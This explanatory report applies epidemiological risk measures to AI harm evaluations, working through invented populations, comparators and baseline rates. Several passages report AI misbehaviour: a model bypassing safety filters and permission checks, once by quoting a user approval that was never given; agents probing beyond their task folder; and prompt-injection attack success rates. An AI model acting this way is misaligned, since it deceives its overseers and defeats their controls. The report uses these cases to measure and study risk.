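# Epidemiological risk measures for AI harm evaluations

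## The risk measures and what AI evaluations report today

Epidemiology is the study of how often diseases, injuries and other harms occur in populations, and of what makes them more or less common. It produces measures such as the number of new cases per 100,000 people in a year, the share of those cases due to smoking, and the number of smokers for each extra death. AI developers use different measures of danger. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports how the model did in tests of its abilities and safety. Most of the numbers in a system card are test scores, refusal rates and experts' ratings.

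Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a typical AI evaluation report, states that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts average 0.221. A public health agency could not use this score to estimate how many more people will fall ill because of the model. Nor can anyone compare it with yearly deaths from air pollution to see which is the bigger problem, because the score is a share of test questions and the death figure is a share of people. Could AI evaluators also report cases per 100,000 people, and for which harms?

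### The measures, worked through one population

Risk is the probability that a defined harm happens to one unit within a stated period. The unit is usually a person, but it can also be an attempted attack or a year of world history. Readers can interpret a figure such as "20 per 100,000" only if they know which harm it counts, in which population, and over what period.

A rate is the number of new cases divided by the total time that people spent under observation, usually in person-years. If researchers follow 100,000 people for six months and count 10 cases, the six-month risk is 10 per 100,000 and the rate is 20 per 100,000 person-years. With a constant rate, risk = 1 − e^(−rate × time). For rare harms, the yearly risk and the yearly rate are almost the same number. For common harms, the risk is lower because people who have already been harmed can no longer have a first case. For example,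 a rate of 0.5 per person-year gives a yearly risk of 39%.

The remaining measures compare R₁, the risk with an exposure, to R₀, the risk under a comparator, also called the baseline risk. The exposure is the contact with AI whose effect evaluators want to estimate, and the comparator is the alternative, such as internet access without AI.

In an invented population of 1,000,000 people, 40% use a chatbot. In one year, a harm such as a first psychotic episode happens to 30 in every 100,000 users and 20 in every 100,000 non-users. That makes 120 cases among the 400,000 users and 120 among the 600,000 non-users, or 240 in all. At the non-users' risk, the users would have had 80 cases, so 40 of their cases are excess.

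| Measure | Formula | In the invented population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative risk (RR) | R₁ / R₀ | 1.5 |
| Risk difference | R₁ − R₀ | 10 per 100,000 per year |
| Number needed to harm (NNH) | 1 / (R₁ − R₀) | 10,000 people using the chatbot for a year, per extra case |
| Attributable fraction among the exposed | (RR − 1) / RR | 33.3% (40 of the users' 120 cases) |
| Population attributable fraction (PAF) | p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)] | 16.7% (40 of all 240 cases) |

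The PAF formula is Levin's, from the 1950s, where p is the share of the population with the exposure. The risk in the whole population is a weighted average, pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, which equals R₀[1 + p(RR − 1)]. Without the exposure, everyone would have risk R₀, so the excess risk is R₀p(RR − 1). Dividing this excess by the risk in the whole population gives the formula. Here the result is 0.4 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.2 / 1.2.

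R₀ cancels in that division, so the PAF does not measure how common the harm is. If the harm were ten times rarer, at 3 per 100,000 in users and 2 per 100,000 in non-users, the relative risk would still be 1.5 and the PAF 16.7%, but the risk difference would fall to 1 per 100,000, the NNH would rise to 100,000 and the number of excess cases would fall to 4. If the risks in users and non-users instead stay at their original levels and chatbot use doubles to 80%, the relative risk, risk difference and NNH do not change, but the number of excess cases rises to 80 and the PAF to 28.6%.

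All this assumes that users and non-users would have had the same risk if nobody had used the chatbot. If lonely people are more likely both to use chatbots and to fall ill, AI did not cause some of the 40 excess cases.

The PAF also leaves out some cases that an exposure helped cause, because it counts only excess cases. *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* (Faustini and Davoli, 2020) describes a distinction that the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins drew in 1988 between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and cases in which the exposure played some causal part. A chatbot might help bring on a psychosis that would have occurred that year anyway. That case is not excess, so the PAF does not count it.

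The epidemiological literature uses "attributable risk" for several different quantities, so readers need to check the formula each time. Faustini and Davoli use it for R₁ − R₀, and note that other authors have used it for various other measures. They define "population attributable risk" as a difference between two incidences, but the formula that follows gives a percentage. Hildebrandt, Bender and colleagues (2006), in *Calculating confidence intervals for impact numbers*, use "population attributable risk" for Levin's fraction and "exposure impact number" for what this report calls the NNH. From here on, this report uses "risk difference" for R₁ − R₀, because that term has only one meaning.

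### What AI evaluators count

Applying these formulas to an AI harm requires knowing how many people are exposed, and how often the harm happens with the exposure and under the comparator. AI evaluators mainly use benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and monitoring of deployed use, and none of these methods provides all three numbers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The 0.58 comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark whose questions include images. Dividing it by the experts' 0.221 gives 2.6, but this is not a relative risk, because the units are questions and the test doesn't measure harm. The experts are also the wrong comparator, because the relevant comparison is between an attacker with the model and the same attacker without it. The score is some evidence that the model has knowledge an attacker might lack, which makes a raised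 risk possible, but it doesn't show how large the increase would be.

Test results may not even predict what would work in a laboratory. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene synthesis companies and then assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire the test, and writes that it is increasingly concerned that the results are poor proxies for whether the designs would work biologically. Benchmark scores also can hardly rise once they are nearly perfect, even if the danger grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, models went from mostly below the human experts in early 2023 to nearly perfect scores.

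Job loss has the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page on a newer model, lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark in which graders compare the AI's work on real freelance projects with a professional's. The score is a share of projects and doesn't measure the share of freelancers who lose their income in a year, which also depends on prices, clients and what other work there is.

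Tests for harm to ordinary users look more like everyday life, but the user is simulated. For Anthropic's longer test conversations, policy experts specify a persona and its tactics, and another Claude model writes the user's messages. On suicide and self-harm, the new model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 94% of conversations (±7 percentage points) on claude.ai, the consumer site, and in 60% (±14) through the developer interface, without the site's standing instructions.

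Multiplying the other 6% by the number of users would not give the number of suicide attempts. Experts built these conversations to push the model towards a bad reply, so they are not a sample of what people actually write, and a bad reply does not necessarily lead to an attempt. To estimate the risk, someone would need to know what share of users have such a conversation in a year, how often the model fails in the real ones, how much a failure changes a person's risk, and how much a good reply lowers it.

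In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to get something harmful out of the model. Anthropic's experts rated the help they got from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Of three chemists, two rated the model level with a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. The scale includes a comparator, which a benchmark lacks. But the ratings are only ranks, so nobody knows whether going from 1 to 2 raises the probability of success as much as going from 2 to 3, or at all. Red-teamers do find the pathway, meaning which harm could happen, by which steps, and which of those steps the model helps with.

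Some evaluations have no comparison group and instead ask participants how they would have done without the model. In one of Anthropic's exercises, biologists worked with specialists in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of the nine participants judged the task impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, quotes similar figures: 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. For the first scenario, graders guessed that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. These are all opinions, and a baseline requires people to attempt the task without the model.

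Red-teaming yields proportions when the attacker is a program, but they depend heavily on the unit counted. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. Anthropic ran an automated prompt-injection attacker 200 times on each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 2 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. The attacker therefore succeeded in 0.07% of attempts and in 14% of scenarios. Which figure matters to a user depends on how many times real attackers try, which laboratory tests cannot determine.

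A human uplift study comes closest to an epidemiologist's comparison because it includes a control group that doesn't use the model. Such studies were rare in mid-2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, lists one study, by Anthropic, among seven developers. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

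A study like this reports results for an exposed group and a comparison group, so a reader can calculate a ratio or a difference between them. But the outcome it measures is the quality of a document. It does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how likely a good plan is to lead to one. Not every release gets such a study. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the trials would be unlikely to change its assessment.

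Only monitoring of deployed use counts real events. Anthropic monitors its own internal traffic and found the new model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions (a completion is one response from the model). In one case, the model got past a check on deletions by quoting an approval that the user had never written. This percentage is a frequency from actual work, although the traffic also includes test transcripts. Because the denominator is completions, the percentage alone is not enough to work out how many such events happen in a year or how many people they affect. At 0.01%, a million completions would contain 100 events and a billion would contain 100,000. There is also no comparator, such as how often a hurried engineer would have got around the same broken check.

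The gap extends beyond one company. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics, such as fairness and privacy scores, from 257 papers. About 57% of the measures assess the model, 43% assess its output, and 25% assess how users interact with the output (some measures count more than once). The team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component of an AI system to harm that users later experienced. The search for papers ended in early 2024, so newer work may have narrowed the gap somewhat.

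Developers cannot derive a risk estimate from the test results, so they describe the risk in words. Anthropic now puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low rather than very low". In an August 2026 post on biology safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. This compares the model with other sources but does not quantify the uplift. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, a relative claim given without a baseline risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic ultimately assigns models to its risk categories based on "vibes", though he adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

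### Why anyone wants the conversion, and the main doubt

The most obvious use of population measures is comparing hazards. Anthropic warns readers not to compare its conversation scores across risk areas because each area has its own rubric, so the 94% on suicide and self-harm and the 100% on child safety don't show which problem hurts more people. Public health agencies can make that kind of comparison with population measures, which Faustini and Davoli describe as a way to find out which exposures matter most in a community. Air pollution shows why the size of the exposed group matters. A daily rise of 10 micrograms in PM10, a standard measure of airborne particles, is associated with about 0.44% more deaths within two days. The effect is weak, but nearly everyone is exposed. A chatbot that slightly raises a common risk in many people could likewise do more damage than one that fails a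 dramatic test, and the test scores would not show it.

Risk measures can also be used to set thresholds. Only 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them. Anthropic sets some thresholds, treating a result as notable if the model matches the experts' average on the virology test or scores above 0.80 on two longer virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 passed all of these, with 0.81 and 0.87 on the longer tasks. But these thresholds mark levels of skill, and nobody set them by deciding how much harm to tolerate. Writing about the next model's card, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic needs to make clear what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. If evaluations reported risks, a regulator could propose a limit such as "no more than one extra case per million users a year", and people could argue about that figure.

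The biological skill that might help someone build a weapon also helps researchers develop treatments, and Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block some harmless work along with the harmful. Weighing the benefits against the harms requires a common unit, such as cases of illness, which a refusal rate doesn't provide. In the invented population, the 40 extra cases of psychosis could be compared with the number of cases of illness the chatbot helped users catch early, with some allowance for how bad each illness is.

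The main doubt about these measures is false precision. A figure per 100,000 looks like a count even when it is a product of guesses, and the uncertainty is large even when the cases were counted. If doctors had correctly recorded all 240 cases in the invented example, chance alone would still give the risk difference a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 16.5 per 100,000, and so an NNH anywhere from about 6,100 to 28,000. Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that such figures should always be reported with a confidence interval. In their British example, smoking, one of the most thoroughly studied exposures, accounts for 15% of deaths from coronary heart disease, with an interval from 5% to 26%.

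Rare harms are harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing. After n independent tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. For a deliberate attack, the usual estimate of expected harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. If each of these could be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the plausible range for the product spans a factor of about 3,000.

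A verbal rating such as "low" is no safer than a published range, because it rests on the same guesses and nobody can check afterwards whether it was wrong, as they can with a range. False precision is therefore a better argument against single figures than against population figures in general. The objection is also much stronger for estimates of rare attacks, where several of the inputs are guesses, than for estimates of harms among ordinary users, where there are cases to count.

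## Defining the exposure, the comparison, the population and the harm

Before calculating anything, researchers have to decide which contact with AI counts as exposure, what to compare it with, whose outcomes to count, and what counts as harm. In the invented population, 400,000 people "use a chatbot", which could mean asking for a recipe once a month or talking to a companion app for three hours every night. Those two uses probably carry different risks. Two teams that agree on every fact about a model can still publish risk differences that differ by a factor of thirty if they choose different definitions.

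### Which contact with AI counts

The broadest definition of exposure is any use of AI. It is easy to ask about in a survey, and it covers harms from products that nobody thought to study separately. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,163 US adults in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but only 17% used AI for health, for example to check symptoms. The exposed share of the population, an input to the PAF formula, therefore depends heavily on which uses the survey question covers.

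A broad definition of exposure also dilutes effects. Suppose that a quarter of users talk to a chatbot daily, that daily use doubles the risk of some harm, and that lighter use doesn't change the risk. A study of "any use" would find a relative risk of 1.25, and readers would wrongly conclude that chatbot use slightly raises every user's risk.

A study of one product can produce findings that a company or regulator can act on, and the company has logs of who used the product and when. But a product can change while its name stays the same. In February 2026 Google released an updated Gemini Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the watchdog newsletter Model Republic, reports that a Google spokesperson said Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro.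 A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Model Republic inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If that inference is right, a study that recorded only the product's name would have grouped together users of two different models.

Recording the model version solves this problem and matches how companies publish evaluations. But companies replace versions within months, and depression or lost work can take longer to develop, so a study of one version may end before the cases appear.

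Companies have their own rules for when a new version needs a new assessment. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version needs one if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. This rule is reasonable for weapons risks, but it could miss changes that matter to ordinary users. For example, an update that made a chatbot more flattering might raise the risk for vulnerable people without making it more capable.

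By measuring hours of use, researchers can check whether more exposure goes with more harm. Parikh and colleagues warn that harm may not rise steadily with use, because moderate use could help people and extreme use could hurt them. Hours also don't distinguish homework help from confiding in a companion app. Besides the intensity of use, Parikh and colleagues want studies to record people's access to AI, the tools they use, their purposes, and how much they depend on AI.

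For misuse, the exposure is usually defined as access to the model, because nobody can log the hours an attacker spends using it. The definition has to state whether the safeguards are on. Anthropic removed them for its bioweapons trial, so the result applies to people who have bypassed the safeguards, not to ordinary account holders.

### People who are exposed without using AI

Parikh and colleagues argue that AI is now a determinant of health, public health researchers' term for things like income, housing and behaviour that shape a population's health. They think AI needs its own methods because it combines several properties: it generates new content, adapts to each person in real time, affects information, behaviour and relationships at once, and changes between measurements.

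The distinction between ambient and personal exposure comes from research on air pollution. Ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air, and personal exposure is what one person breathes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a tool, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient exposure comes from the algorithms that sort news feeds, rank emergency patients or score credit applications, and it reaches people who have never opened a chatbot. Regulation can change ambient exposure, while education can change personal exposure. Researchers can study personal exposure by following individual users over time, but to study ambient exposure they need to compare places, or periods before and after a policy change. The two can overlap, since someone who scrolls through a curated feed has chosen to do so.

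AI can be a mediator or an effect modifier in a study instead of the exposure. A mediator is a step on the path from a cause to an outcome. For example, income may determine which AI tools people can afford, and those tools may then affect their health. AI would be an effect modifier if, for example, a diagnostic tool made a doctor's inexperience matter less. Parikh and colleagues call both roles conjectures, with little direct evidence so far.

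Standard methods for estimating effects assume that one person's exposure doesn't change another person's outcome, and that the exposure is the same for everyone exposed. AI violates both assumptions. The first violation, called interference, occurs because one person's use can change what algorithms show that person's friends. The second, called multiple versions of treatment, occurs because a chatbot adapts to each user, so "daily use" is a slightly different exposure for each person even if the company never updates the model.

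Multiple versions are a smaller problem for a population estimate than interference. An average over versions still describes what happened to that year's users, although it may not apply to next year's product, and a trial can hold the model fixed. Interference changes the risk in the comparison group. Suppose the non-users in the invented population, whose risk is 20 per 100,000, would have had a risk of 18 if chatbots did not exist, and that users would have had the same risk. Comparing users with non-users still gives a risk difference of 10 per 100,000 and 40 excess cases. The true excess is 12 per 100,000 among users and 2 per 100,000 among non-users, which makes 60 cases. If the risk without chatbots would instead have been 22 in both groups, because chatbots make users easier to live with, the true excess is only 20 cases.

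### Compared with what

Marginal risk is a difference, so it can't be calculated until someone chooses a comparator. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several in use, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. The table shows how much the marginal risk of a hypothetical new model changes with the comparator when 8% of attacks attempted with the new model succeed.

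| Comparator | Baseline risk per attempt | Relative risk | Risk difference | Attempts per extra success (NNH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No generative AI, only the internet, books and older software | 2% | 4 | 6 percentage points | 17 |
| The company's previous model | 5% | 1.6 | 3 percentage points | 33 |
| Rival models and open-weight models (which anyone can download) remain available | 7.8% | 1.03 | 0.2 percentage points | 500 |

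All three rows are correct. The company could truthfully announce that its model quadruples attackers' success, or that it adds almost nothing.

A baseline without generative AI stays fixed, so evaluators can use it to measure what AI as a whole has added and to compare evaluations from different years. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google also sets its misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI.

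The world before chatbots no longer exists, and trials can only approximate it. They usually do this with a control group that has today's internet but no chatbot. Today's internet contains a lot of AI-written text, and the participants may have learned some of their skills from a chatbot. A company also cannot bring the old world back by cancelling a release, so a comparison with that world doesn't measure the effect of the company's decision.

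A company's previous model is the most convenient comparator because the company controls both models, can test them under the same conditions, and learns what the upgrade adds. But smaller steps between releases make the difference look smaller. A developer could go from 2% to 8% in thirty releases that each add 0.2 percentage points, and no single release would look dangerous. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* makes this argument and adds that increments also accumulate across developers, so if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

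Comparing a new model with rival models comes closest to the decision a company faces. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects few people. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred to this comparison in their safety policies as of October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it has rigorously confirmed this, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

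Google uses two comparators in the same document. It sets the misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when deciding on a release it also considers which other models are available and how well protected they are. Google could therefore correctly conclude both that a model crosses a danger threshold and that releasing it adds little risk. A reader who sees only one of these conclusions will be misled.

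Williams and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the comparison with rivals. To make it, a company has to know how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work, yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before settling whether that model had crossed a threshold. Attackers might combine two models with different strengths. Harms among ordinary users, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of people using risky models, so a rival's poor safeguards don't make a second risky product harmless. Standards could also erode, because one company's lapse would give all the others a reason to follow. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

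Comparing a model with its rivals is therefore defensible when one company is weighing misuse risk in a release decision, but it is a poor way to track the risk to society. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and warns that every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The obvious remedy is to publish how a model's risk differs from both a fixed baseline without AI and the alternatives now available. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach, with a 2026 policy that commits it to assessing both overall and marginal risk in a report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

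For harm to ordinary users, the comparator is whatever they would have done otherwise. A lonely teenager without a chatbot might phone a friend, scroll through social media or sit alone, and the chatbot's effect depends on which of these it replaces.

### Whose risk, and per what

Conversations are easiest for companies to count, but one person has many of them. If one conversation in a million leads to a harm and the average user has 300 conversations a year, there are 30 harms per 100,000 users per year. That could mean 30 people with one harm each, or 3 people with ten each. A risk per person distinguishes these cases and can be compared with other health statistics.

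The population should also include people who don't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare research that uses only platform data to studying the effects of smoking using only data from cigarette buyers. They found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes, so the data for a full comparison mostly don't exist yet.

For deliberate attacks, the unit can be an attacker, an attempt or a victim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits yearly damage into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. AI could change all four. If a model makes attacks so cheap that criminals try twice as often, with the same chance of success each time, the number of victims doubles but the relative risk per attempt is 1, so studies that use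 the attempt as their unit will miss the increase.

A global catastrophe needs another unit, the world-year, meaning one year of the whole world's history. There is only one world, so researchers have no comparison group and must rely on a model. They can convert the result into a risk per person, but this hides the fact that the harm is concentrated in rare events. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that an attack kills 8 million people equals about 0.1 deaths per 100,000 people per year, although the actual number would be zero in almost every year.

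### What counts as a case

A case definition is the rule for deciding whether a harm has happened. For an attack, researchers could define a case as a workable plan, a finished weapon, an attempted attack or an attack with victims. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because the attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Counting workable plans as cases would therefore overstate the risk of an attack, perhaps by a lot.

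The definition of harm also needs a severity cut-off. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This cut-off is unusually clear for a company policy, but a measure based on it would count zero cases in a year with fifty attacks that each killed a hundred people.

The time horizon matters most for slow harms. A freelancer who loses clients to AI in the first year may have found other work by the third, and a count of job losses would miss a graduate whom nobody hires. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse effects such as labour market disruption.

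Parikh and colleagues illustrate some of these choices with a proposed study of chatbots and depression. It would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis, so that it counts only new cases. The exposure is chatbot use over 12 months, which the researchers would measure with questionnaires and app logs. A case is a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships, because depressed teenagers may seek out chatbots.

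The design is only a sketch, and it doesn't name a comparator, although the paper lists "displacement of other activities" among the main difficulties. Without a comparator, the study could show that heavy users are more often depressed than light users without showing whether they would be better off with no chatbot or with a different one.

### Epidemiology without people

Two other proposals use epidemiological terms but count something other than people. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes recording each exchange between a professional and an AI system in eight fields, including the request, the recommendation, how well the recommendation fits official policy and the evidence, and whether the professional overrode it. An institution could then see, for example, that AI advice on a certain kind of mortgage often conflicts with its lending policy.

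A small test used 19 fictional rheumatology cases, with one treatment plan each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. A Gemini model scored all 57 plans twice, and the scoring was fairly repeatable, with the same policy score for 84% of plans and the same evidence score for 81%. Policy fit was high for 68% of the board's plans, 47% of GPT-4's and 37% of GPT-3.5's. The test involved no real patients, so nobody knows whether a low score goes with worse health. Tempest-Walters accepts this and describes the framework as analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it.

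In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) treat AI agents as the population. They started 200 agents built on nine models, gave each the same 18 data-analysis tasks, and logged what the agents did. The exposure was "curiosity", defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task did not need. The outcome was "probing", defined as going outside the folder, for example by searching the system or trying blocked actions. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks and in 36% of agents. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had already opened an unneeded file in that task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If curiosity causes probing, preventing it would prevent about a quarter of the probing, with an interval from 5% to 38%.

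In a second group of 106 agents, those that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks gave somewhat fewer wrong answers on the next one. If this is causal, having every agent check as often as the top quarter did would prevent about 7% of wrong or missing answers (interval 0% to 14%). Agents built on the same model still differed, with one right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs on the same task.

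This study is closer to real epidemiology because it has a defined population, an exposure that comes before the outcome, and a comparison group. But a developer can start a thousand copies of an agent in a minute, so we can learn little about the world from "36% of agents" without knowing how many agents are at work and what they are doing. Probing also isn't a harm in itself, so estimating the risk to people would require finding out how often probing harms anyone.

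### Two filled specifications

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is a useful starting point for a misuse harm. It defines each scenario by its attacker, target and method. One scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For a user harm, the age group, case definition and 12-month period come from the study proposed by Parikh and colleagues. The other entries in the table are illustrative.

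| Choice | Misuse: ransomware | User harm: adolescent depression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Release of one named model version, with safeguards on, to attackers and defenders alike | At least one hour a day with any chatbot, from app logs, with model versions and purposes recorded |
| Comparator | Two, reported separately: no generative AI, and all other current models remaining available | The same adolescents with no chatbot, free to spend the time as they otherwise would |
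| Population and unit | Firms with fewer than 250 employees in one country; one firm for one year | US adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous depression diagnosis; one person for one year |
| Case definition | Criminals lock or steal a firm's data and demand payment | First depressive episode: a PHQ-A score of at least 11 or a clinical diagnosis |
| Severity | Total cost to the firm of at least $50,000 | All cases, with clinical diagnoses also counted separately |
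| Time horizon | 12 months after release | 12 months of use |
| Result | Extra incidents per 100,000 firms per year | Extra first episodes per 100,000 exposed adolescents per year |

The ransomware column counts victims, so it captures any rise in the number of attempts. Defenders in this column can also use the model, which could make the risk difference negative. The cyber paper instead compares little or no AI use with full use by every attacker in the scenario. This comparison may overstate the effect while some criminals have yet to adopt AI.

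In the depression column, the comparator could instead be the same adolescents using a rival chatbot for the same hours. The risk difference would then compare the two products' designs, which their makers can change. Parents could no longer use the risk difference to judge whether their children would be better off without a chatbot.

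## Estimating how much harm there would be without AI

An experiment can measure the relative risk, but to estimate the number of victims, researchers have to multiply by the baseline risk. If AI doubles a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, it causes one extra case a year for every 10 million people exposed, but if it doubles a yearly risk of 20 per 100,000, it causes 2,000. If researchers' baseline is ten times too low, their estimate of extra cases will be too.

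The baseline is harder to find for some harms than for others. Governments count suicides every year, but most victims of cybercrime never report it, so reported cases undercount it. An attack that blacks out a large part of the United States for a week has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency.

### Suicide and psychosis among a billion users

If a billion people used chatbots and chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health, many users would still die by suicide or develop a psychosis each year. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, its latest estimate, that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) reports an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000 in *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

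*Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* (Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson et al., 2017) found 2,774 people with a first episode of psychosis in 17 areas of six countries, a rate of 21.4 per 100,000 adults per year. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner et al., 2019) pooled published studies, most of them European, and found a rate of 26.6 (confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7).

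| Harm | Rate per 100,000 per year | Expected among a billion users, per year | Per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | 8.9 | 89,000 | 1,700 |
| First psychosis (17 areas) | 21.4 | 214,000 | 4,100 |
| First psychosis (pooled studies) | 26.6 | 266,000 | 5,100 |

According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar estimate. He noted that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week, so if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 of those who die each week are users. This estimate can't show whether ChatGPT caused or prevented any of these deaths, because it assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else.

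If a newspaper published a new case every day for a year, each with a disturbing transcript, the 365 cases would equal 0.4% of the suicides expected that year among a billion users even if chatbots had no effect. A conversation shortly before a death is also weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, because nearly all daily users who die by suicide will have talked to it within a day of dying, whatever the conversation was about.

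A high background suicide rate can hide harm from chatbots, so it isn't a reason to think they probably have no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 890 deaths a year among a billion users, and nobody would notice. The main obstacle to detecting these deaths is that the baseline drifts. The world's suicide rate fell from 9.0 per 100,000 in 2019 to 8.9 in 2021, a difference of 1,000 deaths a year for a billion people. Random variation is a smaller problem, since it would move the yearly total by only about 600 in either direction.

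The users may also differ from the general population. After adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity, the 2017 psychosis study found rates of new psychosis ranging from 6.0 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 46.1 in Paris. Among men aged 18 to 24, the unadjusted rate was 61. If only men of that age used an app, its users would develop psychosis at nearly three times the average rate even if the app caused no cases. A usable baseline has to match the users' ages, sexes and countries, and mostly only the companies have that information.

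The baseline and the count of cases among users also need the same case definition. Jongsma and colleagues counted adults under 65 who contacted mental health services with psychosis, excluding psychoses due to intoxication or physical illness. Half of the patients had symptoms for more than eight weeks before they made contact. This baseline leaves out people who have delusions for two weeks and never see a doctor, so researchers who compare against it can't count such users as cases.

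The source of the records matters even more. In the 2019 review, population registers, which cover all contacts in a health system, gave rates of non-affective psychosis (the group that includes schizophrenia) 9.6 times as high as studies of first contact with a service (interval 2.7 to 31.8). If researchers measured the rate among chatbot users in a national register and compared it with a rate from a first-contact study, they could find a very large difference even if chatbots had no effect.

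Individual cases are useful for finding how AI could lead to harm, since a transcript can show that a model encouraged a delusion. A count of cases can be strong evidence by itself if the harm was almost unknown before AI, because nearly every case is then excess. Suicide and psychosis were already too common for a count alone to be strong evidence.

### Cybercrime, which victims rarely report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, mostly from Americans, with total losses of $16.6 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The central estimate is about thirty times the losses reported to IC3.

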